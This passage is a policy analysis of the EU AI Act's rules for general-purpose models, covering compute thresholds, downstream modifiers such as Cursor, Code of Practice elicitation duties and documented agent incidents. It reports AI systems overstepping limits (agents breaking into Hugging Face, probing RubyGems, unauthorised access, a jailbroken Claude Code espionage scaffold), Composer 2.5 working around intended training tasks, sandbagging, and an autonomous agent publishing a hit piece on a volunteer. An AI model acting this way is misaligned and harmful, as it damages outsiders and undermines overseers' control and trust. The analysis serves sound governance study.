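The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, the Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it can do at least as much as the leading general-purpose models. The provider can try to show that its model is less capable than its training compute implies, but it cannot escape the classification by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

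| | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | 10²³ FLOP, as an indication | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a legal presumption |
| **Duties** | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere | All of these, and also: notify the Commission; evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and attack |

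Only developers of models with systemic risk have to look for dangerous abilities. Other developers have to document whatever tests they ran, but Chapter V does not require them to test whether a model can hack or help with weapons.

Unlike the high-risk rules, Chapter V already applies. Its duties began on 2 August 2025, although models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

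### When a modifier becomes a provider

If Moonshot fine-tunes one of its own models after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and Moonshot's existing duties continue. The rules are less clear when another company fine-tunes the model. Recital 97 of the Act mentions that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when doing so makes the modifier a provider.

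Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier counts as the provider of the new version only if it has significantly changed how general the model is, what it can do, or how much systemic risk it poses. Because that is hard to measure, the Commission adds an indicative criterion that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original training took and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant general threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not. Even specialist guides can make these fallback values look like the main test. For instance, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists them directly under the one-third rule without explaining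 that they apply only when the original figure is unavailable.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the customer supplies the data but the original developer keeps the weights. The European Commission would decide case by case which of them had modified the model, and it suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model may therefore not count as a modifier.

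The Commission expects that regulators and companies building on the model will need to know about a change this large. The modifier will also have used a lot of data, which makes the copyright duties relevant. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission thinks its developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will alter that risk, so the modifier has to assess it.

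The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold could make a company a provider for giving a large model a little extra training, but not for extensively retraining a small one.

The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because it expects modifiers to use more compute over time.

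### How much fine-tuning it takes

For many language models, a simple formula in the guidelines gives a good estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares this threshold with some changes a downstream developer might make, assuming any fine-tuning updates all the weights.

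| Change to the model | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | How far below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that just reaches the line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | On the line |
| Fine-tuning on a large specialist dataset | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 times |
| The bookkeeping firm's fine-tuning on 5,000 letters of 400 tokens each | 2 million | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 million times |
| Adding a scaffold with an email tool | None | 0 | Never reaches it |

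The number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. A modifier who updates all the weights in the ordinary way therefore meets the criterion if the new training used more than a third as many tokens as the original. Few companies have the five trillion tokens this modifier would need. Even if the fallback value of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP applied, the modifier would need about 79 billion tokens to reach it.

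What counts as training compute also depends on whether the model has systemic risk. For a model without it, only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights counts. For a model with systemic risk, the total also includes work such as generating private synthetic data, even if the developer later discards most of that data. But a developer that uses a stronger model's answers to train a weaker one, a method called distillation, need not count the compute that trained the stronger model. A modifier can therefore benefit from someone else's very large training run without getting closer to the compute threshold. Computation that users use for longer reasoning after release doesn't count as training compute either.

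### What changes for a modifier who crosses the line

Under Recital 109, the duties of a modifier that becomes a provider cover only the modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary cover only the data it added. It also needs an EU representative if it is based outside the EU.

These duties are lighter still for a modifier who releases the new model as open source. As long as the model has no systemic risk, its provider need not keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on it, or appoint a representative. The model must meet three conditions:

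- Its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it.
- Its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public.
- Nobody has to pay for access to it, whether directly or through compulsory support contracts, for example.

The Commission accepts licences that require credit or impose proportionate limits on dangerous uses. It does not accept licences that restrict use to research or require a further licence above a certain number of users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi is a borderline case, since it requires only credit, but only from large products. It probably still qualifies, because an ordinary attribution clause would require the same credit from everyone.

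An open-source modifier would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The summary might suggest that the model had learned about software flaws or viruses, but neither document would show how well it could use that knowledge. Even without the open-source exemption, the modifier's documentation would reveal a dangerous ability only if the modifier had tested for it.

The duties are much heavier if the original model already had systemic risk. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. Publishing the weights does not exempt the modifier. These duties include evaluating the model for systemic risks, which could reveal a capability the modifier had not foreseen.

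### Could a cheap but dangerous change count?

Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open-weight model with systemic risk on a few thousand examples, so that it no longer refuses to help with cyberattacks. This takes negligible compute, but the main test in the guidelines is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities *or* systemic risk, and this one plausibly changes its systemic risk significantly.

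Some of the Commission's wording supports treating this company as a provider. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative and says a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. Its guidelines also do not bind the Court of Justice, which could give more weight to the danger than to the compute.

Other parts of the Commission's guidance suggest the opposite. The guidelines explicitly allow exceptions above and below the 10²³ threshold, but the section on modifiers has no similar paragraph. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's compute. It also promises that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive burdens. A small company that relied on those assurances would have good reason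 to object if the AI Office later treated it as a provider.

Legally, the main test could probably cover a modification that uses little compute, but the AI Office seems unlikely to apply it that way except in an extreme case. The Office would also first have to learn of the modification, and Chapter V does not require a company below the threshold to report it.

The rules are less likely to reach someone who adds a scaffold. A scaffold can make a model far more useful to an attacker, but it does not modify the model, so even a generous reading of "significant change" doesn't obviously cover it. If a cheap modification gives dangerous abilities to a model without systemic risk, the modifier would take on only the documentation and copyright duties, even if they became a provider. To require safety testing, the Commission would have to establish that the modified model had systemic risk, for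 example by designating it.

There is still a serious argument for the Commission's reliance on compute. A company can estimate its compute use before it starts, but it learns what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. If duties depended on capability alone, hundreds of thousands of people who share modified models might have to run difficult evaluations to find out whether the law applied to them. Large companies could afford this, but many small firms and hobbyists would probably stop publishing their models or ignore the rule.

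In *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025), the law firm Skadden welcomes the 10²³ threshold as a single, clear and quantifiable test, but warns that the number may soon be out of date.

But the Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. It is a particularly bad one when a model is fine-tuned, since fine-tuning has restored a model's missing knowledge of viruses for less than $80. The one-third compute threshold is therefore very poor at identifying dangerous modifiers, although it works very well for sparing harmless ones.

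Lowering the threshold would not solve this. The Commission's preliminary proposal in April 2025 set a much stricter threshold of 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). That would have put the threshold for modifiers at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* calculates. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this is 700 times lower than the present threshold, but fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would still use only about one-seventieth of the compute needed to reach it. A threshold low enough to cover that fine-tuning would also cover a very large number of harmless customer-service bots.

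### Cursor crosses the line

The Commission's prediction that modifiers would use more compute soon came true. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, eight months after the guidelines came out. The next day Lee Robinson, who leads Cursor's product work, wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base model (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). Cursor's own training must therefore have used about three times as much compute as the base model, which is nine times the threshold. Moonshot also described Cursor's reinforcement learning as "high-compute" in the statement that Willison reproduces.

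Cursor modified the next version more heavily. According to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of that model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that the remaining 15% came in equal parts from Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5.

These shares can also be used to estimate whether Composer passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token, so 32 billion is the better number for the formula. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then on about 15 trillion more for K2.5. Each stage took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which fits the equal shares BestHub reports.

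| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi's share of the compute | About 25% | 15% |
| Cursor's share | About 75% | 85% |
| Cursor's compute as a multiple of Kimi's | About 3 | About 5.7 |
| Estimated total, including Kimi's training | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Kimi K2.5, at about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below the systemic-risk threshold. Both Composer models appear to exceed it, even counting only the compute Cursor added. The guidelines require a company that starts from existing weights to count the compute used to train them, so the table gives the full total. If the estimates are right, the Act presumes that a downstream developer has turned a model without systemic risk into one that has it.

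Cursor might object that a good deal of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at each task, which may not count as directly updating the weights. But Composer 2 would stay under the one-third line only if less than a ninth of Cursor's compute counted, and Composer 2.5 only if less than a seventeenth did. That seems unlikely, since training on an attempt normally takes more operations than generating it.

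The argument Cursor could make that a coding model is too specialised to be general-purpose also looks weak. Composer started from a general model, and the Commission treats code as a form of text. A model that can write almost any kind of software and plan long projects is also very different from the Commission's examples of narrow models, such as models that only play chess or sharpen images.

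It would have a better chance of rebutting the presumption of high-impact capabilities. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3%, compared with 82.7% for GPT-5.5. However, Composer 2.5 practically tied with Claude Opus 4.7, and Cursor advertises its "frontier-level intelligence", which could weaken the company's case with the AI Office.

Neither Cursor nor the AI Office seems to have said publicly whether either model comes under Chapter V. Cursor may have notified the Commission privately, or the two may disagree about the calculation.

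Composer 2.5 also shows why it could be useful for the rules to reach a developer like Cursor. Cursor trained the model on many artificial coding tasks, including some where it had to rebuild a feature that another agent had deleted from a program. Cursor found that the model had developed increasingly sophisticated ways around the intended work. In one case it found a leftover cache file, worked out the file's format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another it decompiled a finished program to reconstruct an interface. Cursor's monitoring tools caught both cases. The skills involved are close to those of a hacker, and Moonshot could hardly have tested for behaviour that arose in Cursor's training.

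Cursor is an unusual modifier, though, because it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. That would make it an ordinary provider regardless of the one-third test. Cloudflare's security agent apparently runs on Kimi K2.5 without further training, so it would have no training compute to count under that test.

### Pressure to raise the threshold

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ compute threshold through a delegated act. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also support a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold,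 while work on the criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Neither the threshold nor the guidelines on modifiers appear to have changed by early December 2026.

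A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models, but it would also change what some downstream developers have to do. If the Commission raised the figure to 10²⁶ FLOP, both Composer models would probably fall below it. Cursor would still have to keep documents and publish a summary as the provider of a general-purpose model, but it would have to test for systemic risks only if the Commission classified its models as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

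## What must the original developer foresee, and who would notice what it missed?

Most companies that fine-tune someone else's model, or build a scaffold around it, never become its provider under the AI Act, because they use far less than a third of the original training compute. The Act therefore leaves the search for dangerous abilities to the original developer, and requires it only if the model has systemic risk. To do that search, the developer has to predict what thousands of strangers will do with the model.

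Nobody may have the duty for Cloudflare's security agent. Cloudflare is apparently not the model's provider, and Kimi K2.5 seems to fall below the compute threshold for systemic risk, so Moonshot does not have to test whether the model can hack unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. For models above the threshold, the duties as written are quite demanding.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

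Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses in the EU. According to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, these include risks from other people's use of the model as well as from its development and sale. The original developer therefore has to consider what others might build with it.

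The definition of systemic risk limits this duty. As the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* quotes it, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, affect the EU market significantly, and be able to spread at scale. The definition covers "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" as well as actual ones. An agent that defrauds a few pensioners would probably not count as a systemic risk, but a model that let anyone automate such fraud across Europe might.

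The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55(2), reproduced in the online guide *Article 55*.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the full text of the part on systemic risk. These are the provisions that matter most for abilities that appear after release:

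| Provision | Wording | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.2 | "user access, inference compute, and/or affordances" | Run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points such as a change in who can use it or what it can act on |
| Measure 3.2 | "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties" | Include open-ended tests that look for these |
| Measure 4.1 | "capability improvements after the time of assessment" | Leave a safety margin for them when deciding whether a risk is acceptable |
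| Measure 5.1 | "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)" | Choose safeguards that meet this standard, given how it releases the model |
| Appendix 1.3.1 | "capabilities to operate autonomously" | Treat autonomy as a possible source of systemic risk, along with long-term planning and tool use |
| Appendix 1.3.3 | "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" | Consider what the model can reach, as well as what it can do alone |
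| Appendix 3.2 | "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" | Vary the scaffold, tools and computing time in tests, and try fine-tuning |

The European Commission cites several of these provisions in its guidance on AI agents, including those on autonomy, tools and elicitation. The chapter applies to models, not systems, but according to its second recital, a risk assessment should cover the software a model may become part of and the computing power available to run it, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable.

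### Which scaffolds should a developer foresee?

Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum standards for elicitation, one of which is that testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". If the scenario involves a criminal group with a few good programmers and some rented chips, the testers must apply at least as much skill and computing power as the group could. A group that has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them, so the developer of an open-weight model should presumably do the same before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

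Testers must also "match the expected use context", for example by giving the model equivalent scaffolds and tools. That context includes any product the developer plans or is considering. It also includes existing products built on similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. A developer therefore can't ignore a well-known hacking scaffold just because it was built for a competitor's model.

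The Code is much less clear about scaffolds that nobody has built yet. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, ask what a developer must do to consider "foreseeable" integration of its model into agents. They also find no guidance on what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, or on who should deal with harm that arises only when several agents interact and no single output is harmful. They want the AI Office to answer these questions because the duties already apply.

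The European Commission says the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". That is probably right, and Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that the Act applies to agents in principle. But they object that a company can't tell how much work the duty involves, and that a developer could plausibly claim to have considered foreseeable agents after trying three scaffolds or thirty.

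An open standard can rise as methods improve, whereas a fixed list of scaffolds would be out of date within months, and developers might prepare their models for the listed tests. But an open standard requires a regulator with enough expertise to recognise when a developer has done too little. The European Commission has begun to publish more detailed advice on the Code, including *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which has a checklist for deciding who inside a company manages systemic risk. No similar advice on foreseeable agents seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

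### Why a careful test can still come out too low

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a practice network during a test has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given a poor prompt, a weak scaffold or too few tokens. It may also have performed badly because it detected the test, which researchers call sandbagging.

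Outsiders have much more time to improve on that result. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, while people can keep experimenting with a released model for years. Suppose only one scaffold design in a thousand brings out a certain ability. A developer that tries 50 designs has about a 5% chance of finding it (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If outsiders try 5,000 designs after release, their chance of finding it is above 99%.

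The calculation exaggerates the outsiders' advantage, because it treats every attempt as an independent random draw. Real users copy one another, and a developer's own testers are usually more skilled and can work on a version without safeguards. But only one outsider needs to succeed, since that person can publish the scaffold for everyone else.

In one well-documented case, tools from Google's Project Zero greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the exercises that had led Meta to call language models poor at finding security flaws. OpenAI had trained the model, but other companies discovered both its apparent weakness and its strength in these tests.

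Developers try to allow for this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies have disclosed about their methods with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. At least one company reported using flexible token limits in its cybersecurity tests and, for some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, reported whether the model succeeded within five attempts. Both methods are more realistic than a single short attempt, since an attacker can usually try again. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss went further by including fine-tuning. METR, an independent evaluator, compared scaffolds to check for under-elicitation.

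Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think it is becoming too expensive to look for the absolute limit of a model's abilities. They favour the narrower question of what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, which is close to the Code's rule about misuse actors. Developers benefit from a standard they can meet, but this one is also easier for outsiders to check because the developer has to state which attacker it had in mind. Goemans and colleagues admit that developers who take this approach might still not anticipate everything downstream users achieve.

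The safety margin in Measure 4.1 has to allow for under-elicitation, later improvements and the failure of safeguards, but the Code says only that its size must be "appropriate". Suppose a company decides that a model becomes too dangerous to release if it completes 60% of a set of simulated attacks, and its testers reach 45%. That margin of 15 percentage points may be too small, since Wei and colleagues' low-budget methods raised one agent's success rate on hacking puzzles by more than 23 points. A smaller margin might be enough if the company's testers had already used the same methods, so the size of the margin should depend on how thorough the testing was.

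### When someone else changes the model

After a model's release, Measure 7.6 of the Code requires a signatory to update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds. Examples include a material change in the model's abilities through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", or a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems.

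The upstream developer may therefore have to assess its model again because of a scaffold someone else built. If someone published an agent that made a systemic-risk model much better at hacking, the model's developer would probably have to repeat its full risk assessment, even though it had changed nothing. The high-risk rules impose no similar duty for a product outside the listed uses.

It's less clear whether a stranger's fine-tuned copy counts as a change to the developer's model. The Code's definition of a model includes different versions of it, but this seems to refer mostly to versions the developer offers. Still, if cheap fine-tuning revealed an ability the developer had missed, that would suggest the original assessment was materially inaccurate, which is also a ground for an update.

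The deadlines depend on who makes the change. A developer that deliberately changes its model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change, but if someone else makes the change, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware that an update is needed. Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities have not changed. A scaffold can spread online in days, so people may be using it while the upstream developer is still testing it.

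### How a missed ability could come to light

If customers reach the model through the upstream developer's API, that developer is in the best position to notice a problem. It can look for suspicious requests and close an account if it finds an agent scanning hundreds of companies for flaws. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models after release, and suggests logging that protects privacy, rewards for people who report faults, and searches of public forums, shared code and known malware.

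Signatories also have to give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one that has already passed assessment. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Outside access may be the most useful measure against unforeseen abilities, because it brings in people with different ideas about what to try. How much it helps will depend on how many evaluators each company accepts, and the Code requires only an "adequate" number.

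If nobody finds the ability by testing, it may come to light through harm. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and Measure 9.3 gives deadlines for the first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights

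Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Suppose criminals use an agent built on downloaded weights to lock a hospital's records. The hospital finds malware and a ransom note, neither of which is likely to identify the model. The police might never identify it either, and then the developer would have nothing to report. The Code tells signatories to follow police and media reports and to make reporting easy for downstream developers, but criminals who build on the model won't report their own attacks.

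OpenAI's incidents in 2026 suggest that reporting can be unreliable even when a developer runs the agents itself. The company told the AI Office that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, which independent security researchers revealed in September. The researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI described the agents' tasks as harmless and said it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

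OpenAI may not have broken the law, because it is unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In the RubyGems case, the public learned what the agents had done about four months later, and OpenAI presumably had better records of their activity than any developer will have of a model running on someone else's server.

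Articles 72 and 73 separately require the provider of a high-risk system to collect information about how it performs after sale and to report serious incidents to national authorities. This could reveal, for example, that a hiring agent had begun to contact applicants' current employers. But no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 at the earliest, and a coding agent or bookkeeping program might never count. Many national authorities were also slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for supervision (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

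### What designation can add

When the European Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, it applies criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The Commission says point (e) of that annex covers autonomy and tool use. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert".

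This could close the gap for models like Kimi K2.5. If researchers showed that a simple scaffold made the model highly capable at hacking, the panel could alert the Commission. If the Commission then designated it as a model with systemic risk, Article 55 would require Moonshot to test the model, report on it and reduce the risks. Moonshot could contest the classification. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so companies that build on the model would also have some warning.

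But designation would come after someone had found the ability, and it would give the duties to Moonshot, not to the company that built the scaffold. It would also do little about copies of K2.5 already downloaded.

| Way of finding out | Model available only through an API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's logs | Works if someone looks for the right pattern | Fails, because the model runs on other people's machines |
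| Forums, shared code and malware | Works if users leave traces | Works if users leave traces |
| Tests by outside researchers | Depends on the access the developer allows | Works well for researchers who can afford to run the model |
| The developer's incident reports | Works if the developer links the harm to its model | Often fails, because the developer may never learn of the link |
| Monitoring of high-risk systems | Listed uses only | Listed uses only, but doesn't rely on the model's developer |
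| Panel alert and designation | Can lead to tests and restrictions | Can lead to tests, but restrictions don't affect existing copies |

Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for researchers to discover what the model can do, which is useful if they find a capability before criminals do. But the developer then has few ways to act on what the researchers find, and more trouble seeing how people use the model.

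### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

For the first year of the model rules, the European Commission promised to treat companies that signed the Code as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out all of it immediately. That changed when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

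In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked companies how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The last two questions are relevant to abilities that a developer has missed. Some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A company that does not answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

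The AI Office has also opened three reporting channels. According to 高, one lets anyone complain about a suspected breach, another is for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and the third lets downstream companies complain that a model's provider has not met its duties. A downstream developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own product could perhaps use the third channel, but that channel is for complaints about upstream developers.

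In September, the Commission warned companies to take incident reporting seriously. In October, Virkkunen said publicly that the AI Office had sent requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews story, reports that the requests concerned the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. The requests cover the same topics as those sent in August, so they may be the same letters. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

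The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit alone. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years.

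No fine or order to withdraw a model seems to have followed by early December 2026. The known requests about incidents concern agents that large developers ran themselves, and none appears to concern an ability that a downstream developer added to someone else's model.

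## Would the EU rules have caught the documented cases?

The AI Act's rules on uses would not have caught three of the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 in which AI agents harmed outsiders. The rules for general-purpose models fit two of the three better, but in both cases the agents had broken into real systems before anyone stopped them.

The incidents are an espionage campaign run through Anthropic's coding agent, an attack on a volunteer programmer that an agent published, and a series of break-ins during security tests. A hiring tool is the comparison, because lawmakers wrote the Act's list with uses like hiring in mind.

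A rule catches a case only if it covers the harm, the change triggers a duty, an identifiable person bears that duty, someone would find out, and all of this happens before serious harm. If a criminal misuses an ability that was already well known, the case is weak evidence of how well the law handles unforeseen abilities.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

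The group had built a scaffold around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and passed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human review took two to ten minutes. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secrets it had discovered, so the operators had to check its results.

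The AI Act's high-risk rules would not have applied. Annex III does not list cyberattacks, so the scaffold did not move Claude Code into a listed use. The group also used no training compute, so it would not have become a model provider under the one-third criterion. Even if the Act had imposed duties on the group, a state-backed spying team would have been unlikely to comply.

The model rules cover the type of harm in the remaining case, Anthropic's. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of cyber offence. A scaffold that greatly improved Claude's hacking could also have required Anthropic to update its risk assessment under the Code of Practice.

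But the duties on model providers began only on 2 August 2025, about six weeks before Anthropic detected the campaign, and models already on the market had two more years to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises companies to work out which of their models qualify for this extra time. Anthropic does not say which version of Claude the group used, so the duties may not yet have applied to that model. Even if they did, the AI Office could not have enforced them until August 2026.

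Discovery worked fairly well. The group's requests went through Anthropic's servers and at peak times arrived at several operations per second, faster than any human operator could have managed. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities, but by then some of the intrusions had succeeded.

Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. It also couldn't see anything the group did with tools other than Claude.

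Whether the scaffold created a new capability is debatable. Anthropic writes that the group's custom work focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities", since the tools were mostly ordinary open-source security software. Goemans and colleagues cite the same scaffold as an example of a complex system getting more out of a strong model. These descriptions are compatible because Claude could already do many of the individual jobs, and the scaffold let it work for days against several targets at once with little help. A developer that tested each job separately could have missed this.

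Anthropic had predicted that such abilities would develop, but says it was surprised by how quickly they developed at scale. The campaign is therefore only a partial test of how the law handles unforeseen capabilities. Much of the harm came from the group's purpose and from the cover story it used to get Claude to cooperate.

### An agent that attacked a software volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Coding agents were flooding the project with poor contributions, so it began requiring that any new code involve a person who understands the change. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's description of the policy.

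In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request to matplotlib for a minor speed improvement. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model use tools and online accounts with little supervision. When Shambaugh closed the request, the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had set up the agent as a social experiment to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent had its own accounts, a blog, and scheduled reminders to look for work and answer comments. The operator switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

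A text file defined the agent's personality, with instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down when it was right, but also not to behave badly or leak private information. The agent could edit this file, and the operator could not say when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The operator supervised the agent mostly through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

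Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His main evidence is a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity, during which long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. But the operator's statement can't be verified, and there are no logs beyond what the agent did in public. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe the agent as having acted independently, which is a stronger claim than Shambaugh, the victim, makes.

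No part of the AI Act fits this case well. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes neither contributing code nor writing a blog. Article 3(4) excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity from the definition of a deployer, so the operator of a hobby project may not have had a deployer's duties. The transparency rules were not yet in force in February, and they would have added little because the agent already identified itself as an AI agent.

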